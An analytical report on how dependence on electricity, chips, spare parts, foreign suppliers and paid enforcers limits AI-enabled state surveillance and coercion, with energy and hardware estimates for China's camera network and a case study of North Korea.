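# How material resource dependence constrains AI-enabled coercive control

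## What rulers depend on, and when dependence limits them

Coercive control means getting a population to comply by watching it and by threatening or inflicting harm or deprivation. (Researchers on domestic abuse use the same term for behaviour within households, but this report is about states and other rulers.) Coercion includes open violence, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems in use from the United States to China, also describes it as a system of threats and intimidation, and a threat can work without anyone carrying it out.

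Rulers need people who can carry out repression and the means to do it. *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence*, an entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, treats a state's coercive capacity as its agents of repression plus the human and technical assets available to them. All of these need upkeep, since soldiers eat, trucks burn fuel, and cameras use electricity and eventually break. Material inputs are the physical things that control consumes or relies on, such as electricity, fuel, food, chips or spare parts. How much the need for these inputs limits rulers who use AI, and for how long, depends on who supplies them and what else the rulers could use.

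### What AI adds

AI-enabled surveillance means using machine-learning systems, such as face recognition or automated reading of messages, to collect and sort data on people. States watched their populations long before these systems existed, and the systems have mainly made doing so cheaper.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union put the cost of having Google's Gemini model analyse video at roughly 10 cents per hour of footage. At that rate, monitoring one camera continuously for a year (8,760 hours) would cost about $876. Without AI, watching the same feed would take more than four people working forty-hour weeks.

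Sorting surveillance material also takes less work now. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a Financial Times investigation of Chinese procurement documents. Officers using Hikvision's newest cameras can type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and the software finds the clips. A manager at the company told the newspaper that police no longer need to go through footage by hand. For written material, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) lists text classification and the mapping of social networks among the language-model abilities that are already part of state surveillance.

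*New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a police dashboard for identifying people in the city of Zhangjiakou. It combines train seat numbers, face-recognition gates at ski resorts and petrol purchases into one profile per person. The security researcher who found it said that police "don't need to send two or three cars" to follow a reporter any more. He had found a demonstration version, though it contained real data. It is therefore better evidence of what the police wanted to buy than of what they do every day.

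The AI developer Anthropic, which argues for keeping China behind in AI, claims in *2028* (2026) that AI will soon be powerful enough for repression at unprecedented scale. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues are more cautious in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (2026). They credit AI with speed, scale and adaptive capacity, but point out that control in China also rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations. The ten-cent hour also calls for caution, because it is the price a customer pays to use a working data centre, and someone has to supply that centre with chips, electricity and technicians.

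### Five relations of need

"Rulers depend on resources" can mean at least five things:

- Machines need inputs.
- Enforcers need pay and food.
- Rulers need producers.
- States need foreign suppliers.
- The population needs supplies, which the ruler may control.

The population's need can strengthen the ruler. The other needs can limit him, each by a different route.

Machines stop when they lose an input they need, which is a problem for North Korea's cameras because the country is short of electricity. Enforcers (the police, soldiers, informers and officials who act on what surveillance finds), unlike machines, can turn on whoever pays them. In a review of research on military rule, Geddes and her co-authors (2014) observe that weapons and training make armed forces potentially dangerous to the people who pay them, and that officers have overthrown many civilian governments since the Second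 World War.

Producers are the farmers, miners, power-station crews and taxpayers whose work a ruler depends on. How much they can ask in return varies with appropriability, meaning how easily the ruler can find, measure, seize and store what they produce, and with whether he has rent, which is income from owning a resource rather than from taxing people's work. (A state that lives mainly on rent is a rentier state.) A long line of scholarship, which *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) traces to the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, holds that rulers under military pressure struck fiscal bargains with society because they needed the revenue. The same paper reports that autocracies with strong allies were an exception. They raised taxes in the short term and took what they could but failed to build durable fiscal institutions, so the need for money did not by itself produce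 a lasting settlement.

Foreign suppliers matter most at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain controlled by so few parties that one of them can cut others off. Advanced AI chips are the current example. Anthropic sees access to them as the critical bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

Rulers are less constrained when the population depends on them, because a family that relies on state rations could lose them by protesting. Slater and Fenner (2011), in *State Power and Staying Power*, name four mechanisms by which authoritarian regimes use the state to last: coercing rivals, extracting revenues, registering citizens and cultivating dependence. Albertus, Fenner and Slater (2018) develop the last of these into a theory of "coercive distribution", in which a regime hands out benefits partly to undercut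 rival elites and partly to keep the masses dependent on it.

One input can be part of all five relations. Diesel fuels police trucks, tractors, commuter buses and the generators that power camera servers, and it may be imported. When supply falls, as under Cuba's fuel blockade, the ruler usually has some say in who goes short first, so a shortage that limits his use of cameras and police trucks can also make his subjects more dependent on whatever he still distributes.

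### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, supplied a way to compare these relations. He objected to treating power as an attribute of a person. "X has power" is empty, on his account, until one adds over whom. He located power in the other party's dependence, which he took to have two determinants. The dependence of A on B

1. rises with A's motivational investment in goals that B can help or hinder, and
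2. falls with the availability of those goals to A elsewhere, allowing for what the alternatives cost.

B's power over A is the amount of resistance on A's part that B could potentially overcome, and it equals A's dependence on B. The relation also runs in the other direction, which gives a pair of equations:

$$P_{BA} = D_{AB} \qquad P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

Here $P_{BA}$ is B's power over A and $D_{AB}$ is A's dependence on B. If A is a ruler and B is the crew of his only power station, the crew's power over him grows when he electrifies more of his policing and shrinks when he buys generators. His power over the crew depends on how badly they need his wages and goodwill. Emerson argued that even when the two dependences are equal, each side may continue to exert profound control over the other.

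Emerson's equations specify only that dependence rises with need and falls with alternatives. He left the question of how the two combine to empirical research. The equations therefore can't be used to calculate how dependent a ruler is, but they can be used to tell whether a new pipeline or army unit increases or decreases that dependence.

Emerson thought the availability of alternatives did more to explain whom a group values than the importance of what each member provides. He leaned towards scarcity, rather than importance to the game, as the reason a baseball pitcher is worth more than a centre fielder. By the same reasoning, a regime that could not survive a month without bread may have little to fear from any one farmer but much to fear from the only six engineers who can repair its servers.

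The parties in Emerson's theory are persons or groups, so a server's need for electricity gives nobody power unless some person or group can withhold the electricity. A drought that empties a hydroelectric reservoir can shut off a city's cameras without giving anyone power over the ruler. Material constraint is therefore broader than Emerson's idea of power. It is any limit on the reach, intensity or duration of coercion that comes from dependence on material inputs or on those who supply them.

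Lopsided relations also tend to change. Emerson derived four ways in which the weaker party can restore balance. It can want the thing less, find other sources, give the stronger party more reason to value the relation, or deny the stronger party its alternatives, usually by combining with others in the same position, as workers do in a union. A ruler who depends on one chip supplier could run smaller models, buy from smugglers, or offer the supplier's government something it wants. In 2012 the political scientist Eva Bellin noted that many Middle Eastern regimes kept foreign backing after the Cold War because they could serve Western security interests, including a reliable supply of oil and gas. Because rulers have a motive to reduce their dependence, a measurement of it may soon be out of date.

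### Sharp's sources of power, and an objection

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Gene Sharp (1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions (punishments the ruler can impose). Each comes from the society the ruler governs and depends on people who could withhold it. Even sanctions do, since subjects have to staff the police.

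Sharp added that rulers need more assistance as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. AI casts doubt on this, because the Zhangjiakou dashboard gives more detail than following someone by car and needs fewer people to do the watching. A defender of Sharp could reply that rulers now depend instead on the people who make chips, maintain databases and supply electricity. Surveillance could become cheaper whether rulers need as much assistance as before, from different people, or need less and are therefore freer.

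Brian Martin's *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989) is mostly sympathetic, but argues that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects leaves too much out. Workers can in principle walk off the job, but status, skill, pay, gender and ethnicity divide them, the regime has won some of them over with favours, and employers can often recruit replacements. Martin also thought the theory should include technology. Small-scale solar power suits self-reliance, while fossil fuel more easily suits central suppliers. A community that can feed and shelter itself is better placed to resist.

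Sharp held that noncooperation works only if it is widespread, continues despite punishment, and is supported by organisations that can act independently of the state. Martin objected that the theory gives little help in working out when people will meet these conditions. In Emerson's terms, a ruler depends very little on any one miner but heavily on miners as a group, so their power depends on whether they can act together. Carrozza and colleagues find that surveillance has made it significantly harder for Chinese dissidents to organise anonymously. A ruler may therefore depend on producers as much as ever while they lose the ability to use that dependence against him.

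### How long until a shortage binds

None of this has a clock in it, and "for how long" is half of the question. What matters for timing is the difference between stock, which is whatever is already installed or stored, and flow, which must keep arriving. When a flow stops or shrinks, a simple measure gives the delay:

$$\text{time until a shortage binds} = \frac{\text{stock}}{\text{daily use} - \text{alternative supply}}$$

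Suppose a ruler has enough diesel in storage for 60 days of ordinary use when his main supplier imposes an embargo. With no other supply, the stock lasts 60 days. If other sources cover 40% of daily use, he draws only 0.6 of a day's worth from storage each day, so the stock lasts 60 / 0.6 = 100 days. Each further increase in cover extends the stock by more than an equal increase before it. The stock lasts 300 days at 80% cover and 1,200 days at 95%, and it never runs out if other sources meet all of his daily use.

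A ruler can also make fuel last longer by rationing it. If the army and police burn a tenth of the country's diesel and he cuts everyone else off on the first day, a stock that would have lasted the country 60 days will last the enforcers 600, even with no alternative supply. The national 60-day figure can therefore badly understate how long coercion can continue. But the people he has cut off include those who grow the enforcers' food and carry coal to the power station, so the enforcers may run short of food or electricity well before day 600.

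For equipment, daily use means the rate at which units fail. If a tenth of a network's 10,000 cameras fail each year, and the operator has 2,000 spares and can get no more, the spares last two years. The network then starts to shrink, but half of it would still be working more than six years later. Here "binds" marks the start of a decline, which can be slow. Losing grid electricity, by contrast, stops a camera at once unless it has a battery or generator.

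The formula also applies to soldiers' pay, with reserves as the stock and revenue as the alternative supply. But soldiers can foresee the money running out, and may act before it does.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Material dependence limits coercion" could mean that shortage makes control more expensive, that it limits how far control can extend, or that it brings rulers down or forces them to bargain. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

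To show that shortage makes control more expensive, one would want evidence that the same patrols and working cameras take more money or labour than before, and a comparison with places the shortage did not affect. The Decoder reports that Chinese agencies are installing local AI computers partly to save on cloud fees, which shows that police forces watch their budgets but is not evidence of shortage. Higher costs also do not always restrain rulers. Bellin, discussing the cost of mass repression in general, cites the killings at Hama in Syria and at Tiananmen as cases where very high costs did not deter elites.

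Showing that a missing input capped a ruler's reach requires evidence of districts, hours or groups that he tried to watch or punish but could not, because he could not obtain the input even by paying more. It also requires ruling out other causes. In China, for example, Carrozza and colleagues report that recorded incidents of dissent have continued to rise as digital control has deepened, and that protest against the 2022 lockdowns spread despite heavy censorship. They attribute these limits on control to unpaid wages, seized land, polluted water and people's skill at evasion, and nothing in their account suggests that the cameras lacked chips or power.

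Bellin's *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004) gives the best support for the claim that shortage topples rulers or makes them bargain. She argues that the coercive apparatus disintegrates from within when the military cannot pay its recruits and the security forces cannot count on arms and ammunition. Her main example is sub-Saharan Africa, where long fiscal crises left soldiers unpaid and equipment decaying, which made room for people to press for democracy. But she distinguishes the capacity to repress from the will to do so. Shortage fits the case of Benin in 1989, where rulers had the will but lacked the capacity, but not that of South Korea in 1987, where they lacked the will. In eastern Europe, the loss of Soviet backing damaged both will and capacity, so the effect of material shortage is hard to isolate. Bellin also doubts that any single variable is universally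 necessary or sufficient for democratisation.

A fair test of whether shortages bring down rulers would also count the rulers who suffered comparable shortages and stayed in power. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, which uses a database of repressive spells from 1976 to 2006, finds no support for the idea that economic sanctions end them, and finds that political democratisation plays the crucial role. Sanctions often let some supplies through, so this is weaker evidence about actual shortage than about sanctions as a policy, but it still counts against expecting outside economic pressure to end repression reliably. Bargains are harder to trace than collapses, because a ruler can grant miners a raise or farmers a better price and remain in office. Attributing such a concession to shortage would require knowing when supplies ran low, who was withholding them, and what the ruler had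 refused before.

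## The electricity and equipment that mass surveillance uses

A surveillance camera draws roughly as much power as an LED light bulb. Sending the images, storing them and working out what they show can take anywhere from almost no power to far more than the camera uses, depending mostly on what the ruler wants to know.

### From the camera to the police desk

A surveillance camera at a railway station records perhaps 25 pictures a second. At two megapixels, the raw colour video would come to about 1.2 billion bits a second, so a chip inside the camera compresses it. This example assumes that the compressed video takes 2 million bits a second and that the whole camera draws 10 watts. A plain indoor camera may need half as much power, while motors for panning and infrared lamps for night vision increase it.

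A cable or radio link then carries the video to a recorder or data centre. Two watts per camera is a reasonable allowance for the switches and routers along the way. This is a small amount, but if any device on the route loses power, the video doesn't get through.

The storage a camera needs depends on how long the operator keeps the footage. At 2 million bits a second, one camera fills 21.6 gigabytes a day. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is installing AI cameras on its campus, keeps data for up to 30 days, according to a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *MIT to Become Hotbed of AI Video Surveillance* (2026). Thirty days of footage from one camera would take about 650 gigabytes, so a 20-terabyte hard drive drawing about 8 watts could hold a month of video from 30 cameras. Small recorders in shops and police stations use more electricity per camera. One that draws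 15 watts and serves six cameras adds 2.5 watts to each.

The next step is to match the man's face. Software finds it in the picture, and a neural network reduces it to a list of numbers, commonly 512 of them. Two pictures of the same person should give similar lists, so a computer compares the new list with stored ones and raises an alert if any is close enough. At four bytes a number, one list for each of China's 1.4 billion people would take up less than 3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Comparing the man's list with every one of them would take about 1.4 trillion arithmetic operations, and far fewer with an index or a short watch list.

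Some cameras do part of this work themselves. Hanwha, the maker of most of MIT's new cameras, markets them as able to recognise faces, licence plates and vehicles in real time.

The alert is a few kilobytes of data. It goes to a person who has to decide how to respond, using a computer and a couple of screens that together draw perhaps 100 watts, as much as ten cameras.

### Recognising a face and interpreting a scene

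Police can use a face matcher to find out that a particular man passed the station at 8:14. To find out that he seemed to be waiting for someone, they need a multimodal model, which takes in pictures as well as text and answers in words. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) gives examples of what officials now look for, such as a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times in a short period. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," said a European official whose country uses the technology in its cities.

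Reading a picture with a multimodal language model takes much more computing than matching a face. A face-recognition network typically performs about ten billion operations per face. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token it reads. A token is a word fragment or a small patch of an image. In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small multimodal model whose language part has 1.5 billion parameters, on pictures that averaged 1,204 tokens. Reading one picture therefore took at least 3.6 trillion operations, several hundred times as many as a face match, before the model generated any text.

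Liao and colleagues metered the power supply of two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 5 with an add-on AI chip and an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, while a model running on them answered 30 questions about images. Each answer took 64 joules on the Pi and 78 on the Jetson, about as much energy as a 10-watt camera uses in seven seconds. Processing the image took about 7 joules, and most of the rest went on writing an answer of around 120 tokens. An operator who wants only a one-token verdict, such as yes or no, uses much less energy, about 7 joules on the Jetson and 14 on the Pi for a large image.

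Larger models running on data-centre hardware use similar amounts of energy. *Modality Inflation* (Moghadampanah, Rezaei Shahmirzadi and colleagues, 2025) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2020. InternVL3 used about 7.4 joules per image when it processed 32 images at a time at the chip's top speed. This figure excludes the energy used to generate the answer and to run the rest of the server. LLaVA-OneVision used much more, about 105 joules to take in one image, because it cuts each picture into tiles and so produces thousands of tokens.

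The estimates below use 10 joules for a glance, in which the model processes a picture and returns a word, and 70 joules for a written answer. Both could be too low for a system that police would want to rely on. The small model in *Seeing at the Edge* got only 60 to 64% of the 25 gradable questions right. A model may also need video instead of stills, because behaviour unfolds over time. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that video inputs use between 1.3 and 15 times as much energy per token as text, against 1.1 to 5.2 times for images. Preparing the video can also keep the server's ordinary processors so busy that the GPU handles fewer requests at once.

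### A national estimate

If $N$ cameras each need $w$ watts for themselves and $s$ watts for network and storage, and a model spends $E$ joules on a picture from each camera every $t$ seconds, the whole system draws

$$P = N\left(w + s + \frac{E}{t}\right)$$

because a joule per second is a watt. Suppose China has 700 million cameras, about one for every two people. At 10 watts each they draw 7 gigawatts, or 61 terawatt-hours (TWh) over a year. China generates roughly 10,000 TWh a year, so the cameras would take about 0.6% of it.

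The table adds the other steps one at a time, each for all 700 million cameras.

| Use | Watts per camera | TWh a year | Share of China's generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 10 | 61 | 0.6% |
| Network and storage | 5 | 31 | 0.3% |
| A glance every 10 seconds | 1 | 6 | 0.06% |
| A glance every second | 10 | 61 | 0.6% |
| A written answer every 10 seconds | 7 | 43 | 0.4% |
| A written answer every second | 70 | 429 | 4.3% |
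| A written answer for each of 25 frames a second | 1,750 | 10,700 | 107% |

The table omits face matching because it uses so little power. At 0.1 joules per face and one face per second, it would add 0.1 watts per camera.

Running the cameras, network and storage, and having a model check each camera every ten seconds, would take 98 TWh a year, or about 1% of China's generation. With 300 million cameras at 5 watts each, plus 2 watts per camera for network and storage, and no large model, the total falls to 18 TWh. It rises to about 610 TWh, or 6%, if all 700 million cameras draw 20 watts each, network and storage add 10 watts per camera, and a model writes an answer for every camera every second. Cooling and the rest of the server could double the figures for the models. China's grid could still supply any of these systems, but not one in which a model writes about every frame, which would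 take more electricity than the country generates.

A state would struggle to get enough processors before it struggled to get enough electricity. The timings that Moghadampanah and colleagues give for InternVL3 imply that one A100 processor can analyze about 39 images a second. Analyzing one image from each of 700 million cameras every ten seconds would mean processing 70 million images a second, which would take about 1.8 million A100s running continuously. Analyzing one from each camera every second would take about 18 million. Newer chips can each process more images, but the state would still need a very large number of advanced processors, and obtaining them is a separate problem.

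Putting a small computer beside each camera would spread the computing load, but it would also waste power. The boards that Liao and colleagues tested drew 4 to 6 watts when idle, which comes to 25 to 35 TWh a year for 700 million cameras. The Raspberry Pi also overheated within 17 minutes and slowed by about a quarter when it ran the model on its ordinary processor instead of the AI chip, even with a fan in a 20°C room.

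Filtering footage with narrow software first would use less electricity. Suppose a simple detector monitors all the footage and calls on the large model for only 1% of the seconds in a day. If the model writes a full answer each time, it uses an average of 0.7 watts per camera, or about 4 TWh a year nationally, instead of 429 TWh. The number of processors needed falls in the same proportion. However, the large model then misses whatever the detector fails to flag, which may include the unusual behaviour it was meant to find.

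Narrow systems can also run on much less powerful chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, calls data centres the foundation of China's mass surveillance system and describes a 2024 government contract for a vocational school in the Uyghur region. American processors, graphics cards and face-recognition hardware at the school track students' movements, meals and compliance with curfew in real time. The chips in the contract are too weak to fall under American export controls on AI chips. A shortage of the best processors would limit how much footage China could interpret with a large model, but it would not affect a system like the school's.

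Judging by prices, electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI surveillance. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a 10-watt camera costs less than $9 a year to power. Having AI analyze its footage costs $876 a year at Stanley's price for Gemini, a hundred times as much. For 700 million cameras, that is about $6 billion for electricity and $613 billion for the AI, which is roughly 3% of China's annual economic output. If the model analyzes one image a second, using 10 joules each time, an hour of footage takes a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour, worth a tenth of a cent out of the 10 cents charged. The rest has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit. A state with its own servers would pay less than a retail customer, and one that sampled footage or filtered it first would pay much less still.

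Equipment also wears out. If a tenth of the cameras fail each year, China needs 70 million new ones annually to keep the same number running. Storing 30 days of footage from all of them takes about 23 million of the 20-terabyte drives, and if a drive lasts five years, 4.5 million need replacing each year. China makes cameras in enormous numbers, so replacement is mainly a matter of money. A country that has to import them needs foreign currency and a willing seller every year.

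### North Korea's cameras

North Korea is such a country, and it is also short of electricity. For *Digital Surveillance in North Korea*, a study for the Stimson Center's 38 North project, Williams and Slavney (2024) used state television footage, technical journals, satellite images, interviews with 40 people who had left the country and a survey of 100 who still lived there. They reached people through existing contacts, so the survey can't show what share of the population lives near a camera.

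Cameras had clearly spread. About half of the surveyed residents had seen them, whereas few of the escapees, most of whom left before 2020, described widespread use. Television reports showed cameras in city classrooms, where a head teacher could zoom in on a single pupil or the teacher. Traffic cameras covered five junctions in Pyongyang in 2014 and at least 42 by the end of 2019. State media had reported face recognition at the main international airport. The government had also taken fingerprints and photographs for new identity cards, and could use them to build a national database. But Williams and Slavney found no evidence of an integrated nationwide system like China's.

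They name unreliable electricity as a key reason. Escapees from Pyongyang remembered having power for several hours a day, while some from rural towns had it for only a handful of days a year. The state gives factories priority, which leaves many neighbourhoods without power. One former Pyongyang resident, who left in 2015, said cameras were on government buildings but not in residential areas, and thought the unstable supply was why. This was a guess about official motives, though several other interviewees made the same one.

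Delivering electricity reliably to every camera is probably harder than generating enough of it. According to Chinese customs data reported in South Korean media, North Korea imported at least 100,000 cameras between 2009 and 2012. At 10 watts each, they would draw one megawatt in total, which a small hydroelectric plant can supply. But the grid would have to deliver 10 watts to each of 100,000 places at every hour of the day, and it may deliver nothing to a given street for weeks.

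Limited network capacity is a second constraint. In many areas data travels only over 3G mobile networks, which Williams and Slavney think probably can't support large-scale surveillance. Pyongyang's newer Wi-Fi service offers 70 million bits a second, enough for 35 streams like the one from the station camera if it carried nothing else. North Korea began installing a 4G network in late 2023, which should ease the problem.

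Many North Korean systems avoid the network by running on computers close to the cameras. Researchers at Kim Il Sung University described software that reads a licence plate in about 70 milliseconds with 96.1% accuracy. A plate number with a time and place takes up fewer than 100 bytes, which even a poor mobile connection can carry. Local processing can therefore track a car without sending any video, but it doesn't let an officer in the capital search last week's footage from a provincial town.

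Telephone interception shows more clearly how equipment limits the reach of surveillance. When North Korea planned its first 3G network with the Egyptian company Orascom in 2008, the initial specification allowed for up to 2,500 targets, with 300 calls and 300 data sessions monitored at once. There was already a plan to double the number of targets. Once police were monitoring 300 calls, they would have had to drop one or buy more equipment to listen to another.

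It is harder to say how much of the gap between North Korea and China comes from electricity. Cameras cost hard currency, and in 2020 the North Korean government reportedly spent 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, on more cameras for its border with China. The country also has an older surveillance system that needs no mains power, in which neighbourhood leaders each watch 20 to 40 households. By some estimates, one person in 20 takes part in surveillance of some kind. Williams and Slavney think this makes buying cameras less urgent. They also found no solar-powered cameras, although solar panels are common in the country, and infer that something besides electricity, such as the weak network, must be limiting camera use.

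More recent reports suggest that the limits have loosened, at least in northern cities. In 2025 Isihimaru and Kang, writing for the news agency ASIAPRESS, reported accounts from two unnamed people inside the country. One, in a city in North Hamgyong province, said that from late August the authorities had put up many more cameras at statues, crowded places and "Revolutionary History Research Rooms" (propaganda halls about the Kim family), and had replaced older cameras with better Chinese ones. This source had seen the monitoring screens for one hall, where blue squares appeared on people's faces and clicking on a square showed who the person was. A special police department watched the feeds in shifts around the clock. The other source, in the border city of Hyesan, said the authorities had been installing high-performance cameras there since 2024 and had recently updated them again.

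One set of screens suggests that face recognition now works outside the airport, in a provincial city, in a country where the power grid still fails. It can't establish the broader conclusion of the source in North Hamgyong, that the authorities now know everything wherever people go. The cameras have also replaced some guards. The source said that guards at these sites no longer stand at fixed posts and only patrols remain.

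### Keeping cameras on when the lights go out

The statues and research rooms that Isihimaru and Kang describe stay brightly lit at night despite the power shortages, because somebody has decided to supply them ahead of homes. This is easy to do when a monument, factory or police station has its own supply line, since the grid operator can leave that line on and switch off the rest. A camera on an ordinary street usually shares a line with the flats around it, so the operator can't keep the camera on without supplying the whole street. If priority supply were a ruler's only way to keep cameras running, the cameras would probably cluster around official buildings, monuments and large workplaces, which is where residents in the 38 North survey tended to see them.

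Batteries can keep cameras running when the grid is off. A 10-watt camera uses 240 watt-hours a day. A 12-volt, 100-amp-hour battery, a common size for home solar systems, stores 1,200 watt-hours, enough to run the camera for five days, or two and a half if the owner drains it only halfway to prolong its life. Charging the battery at 100 watts for three hours replaces a day's use and covers some losses. Pyongyang's several hours of power a day would be enough to run cameras around the clock. In a town with electricity for only a few days a year, the battery would run out within a week of the power going off.

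Adding AI at the camera shortens these times. The Pi with its AI chip drew about 6.7 watts when it answered questions continuously, and the Jetson drew about 14. The same battery, drained completely, would run a camera and a Pi for three days, or a camera and a Jetson for two. Face matching on the camera's own chip uses so little power that it would barely change the running time.

Solar panels can power cameras in the countryside where batteries alone are not enough. If winter sun gives the equivalent of two and a half hours at full output a day, a panel of about 150 watts would support a 10-watt camera after losses. Such a panel is a modest purchase for a state, so the lack of solar-powered cameras in North Korea is evidence that electricity is not the only constraint.

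During a blackout, a live alert needs backup power at the camera, the mobile mast, the switches, the server and the police desk, and it fails if any one of them goes down. A recording is more robust because it can stay on a memory card until an officer collects it after the power returns. A 256-gigabyte card holds nearly 12 days of video at the rate assumed for the station camera. A blackout along the route may therefore prevent a man's immediate arrest but still leave enough evidence to convict him a week later.

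Other kinds of surveillance rely on records from phones, payment apps and television boxes, which people have to charge or plug in themselves. Williams and Slavney note that the logs of a North Korean streaming service could show whether someone was at home on a given evening, though they found no evidence that the state uses them this way. A ruler who keeps the cameras running but lets households go without power loses some of this information. The loss is smaller for phones, because a short charge lasts for hours and phone masts can have their own batteries.

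Private citizens can buy cameras and batteries too. Escapees told Williams and Slavney that better-off families in Pyongyang point cameras at the street so they can see the police coming in time to hide forbidden films. The news site Daily NK reported that in July 2023 the authorities in Hyesan ordered residents to take down their cameras.

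## Chips, gases and other inputs that come from abroad

North Korea's newer cameras come from China. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the processors in China's data centres, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them on Dutch machines. All of these firms use metals that China refines. A government anywhere along this chain could try to limit what a ruler does by refusing to sell to him. Whether that works depends on where else he can buy and how much equipment he already owns.

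### How a supplier gains leverage

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why buyers in the world economy often lack the alternatives that, in Emerson's theory, would make them less dependent. It describes trade, finance and communications as networks of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, joined by ties. New members tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most connections, because doing so is cheaper or more useful, and over time a few nodes become hubs. Businesses build these hubs to save money, and governments later discover other uses for them.

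A state can use a hub in a network to collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use requires legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the necessary orders. The United States and its allies had both for SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, so they could read its records and exclude banks from it. American authorities could also gather information from internet companies, but they had no institutions for demanding that those companies cut other countries off.

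Farrell and Newman think network hubs entrench themselves in the short to medium term, because a challenger has to persuade many users to switch at the same time, though they accept that networks may change in the longer run. They were arguing against the international relations theorists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had expected lopsided networks to even out as competitors filled the gaps. The disagreement matters to a government planning an embargo because it affects how many years the government can expect to have before the target finds another supplier.

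Farrell and Newman's theory excludes commodities that a significant number of suppliers sell and that need no network infrastructure. Ordinary surveillance cameras come fairly close to that description, although Chinese companies dominate the market. Advanced processors are very far from it.

### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* describes these machines as the only tools that can print features below 7 nanometres. Chinese chipmakers have come close to that limit with older machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

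An AI processor also needs very fast memory next to it. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. They also depend on ASML, from which SK hynix ordered $7.9 billion worth of EUV machines in March 2026. Another factory then joins the memory to the processor in a single package, and TSMC does much of this work too. A buyer who loses access to any of these stages can't get a finished AI processor, even if many suppliers compete at the others.

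The American government has authority over parts of this supply chain outside the United States. It claims the right to control foreign-made chips produced with certain American technology, which most chip factories use. Farrell and Newman's theory requires this kind of legal authority.

Simpler chips are made in more places than advanced ones. Taiwan and South Korea each have 18% of the world's chipmaking capacity, according to industry figures in Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Almost two thirds is therefore in other countries, much of it in China. A face-recognition terminal can use chips from many of those factories.

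China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, because it refines the large majority of them. Rare-earth magnets drive the arms in hard drives and the motors in panning cameras, and a rare-earth compound polishes wafers. The news agency dpa-AFX's *Exportkontrollen auf Helium* (2026) describes China's export controls on rare earths as a means of political pressure on its trading partners. In Emerson's terms, the United States and China depend on each other, so an American official who tightens chip controls has to consider what Beijing might withhold in return.

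Chip factories can't do without helium. They use it to cool wafers and carry reactive chemicals. They also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its atoms slip through holes that stop other gases. Producers extract helium from a few natural gas fields that are unusually rich in it. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025. Helium is a commodity, but it has few suppliers, it travels in special refrigerated containers, and chipmakers have to approve a new supplier before using its gas. The helium trade therefore resembles a network with hubs more than Farrell and Newman's exclusion of commodities would suggest.

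### What an embargo does to equipment already in place

An embargo stops new deliveries and leaves everything already installed where it is. If a share $d$ of devices fails each year and the owner can replace none of them, the share still working after $t$ years is

$$(1-d)^t$$

If 15% of the working devices fail each year, 85% still work after one year and 44% after five. The 15% is an illustrative assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

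| Failure rate per year | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years until half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 |
| 15% | 85% | 44% | 20% | 4.3 |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% | 1.9 |

Real equipment doesn't fail this smoothly. If a city installs all its cameras in one year, it may lose few of them for several years and then many at once. Commercial lifespan is also a poor guide to the failure rate. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI processors lose value quickly because more efficient generations replace them. A ruler under embargo can't get the new generation, so he has good reason to keep the old one running.

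Some systems decline faster than their parts. Suppose cameras and the recorders they feed both fail at 15% a year. After five years 44% of the cameras still work, but only 44% of those are attached to a recorder that also works, which leaves about 20% of the original feeds. Technicians can get most of the way back to 44% by connecting the surviving cameras to the surviving recorders. They can also use parts from broken machines to repair others.

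Stockpiled spares only postpone the decline, as in the earlier camera example. Smuggling and domestic production do more, because they continue. If they supply new devices each year equal to a share $m$ of the original network, the share working after $t$ years becomes

$$\frac{m}{d} + \left(1 - \frac{m}{d}\right)(1-d)^t$$

Suppose the embargo blocks three out of every five replacements, so that $m$ is 6% while $d$ is 15%. After five years 67% of the network still works, and the network later levels off at 40% of its original size. If smugglers and local factories together supply the full 15%, the network doesn't shrink.

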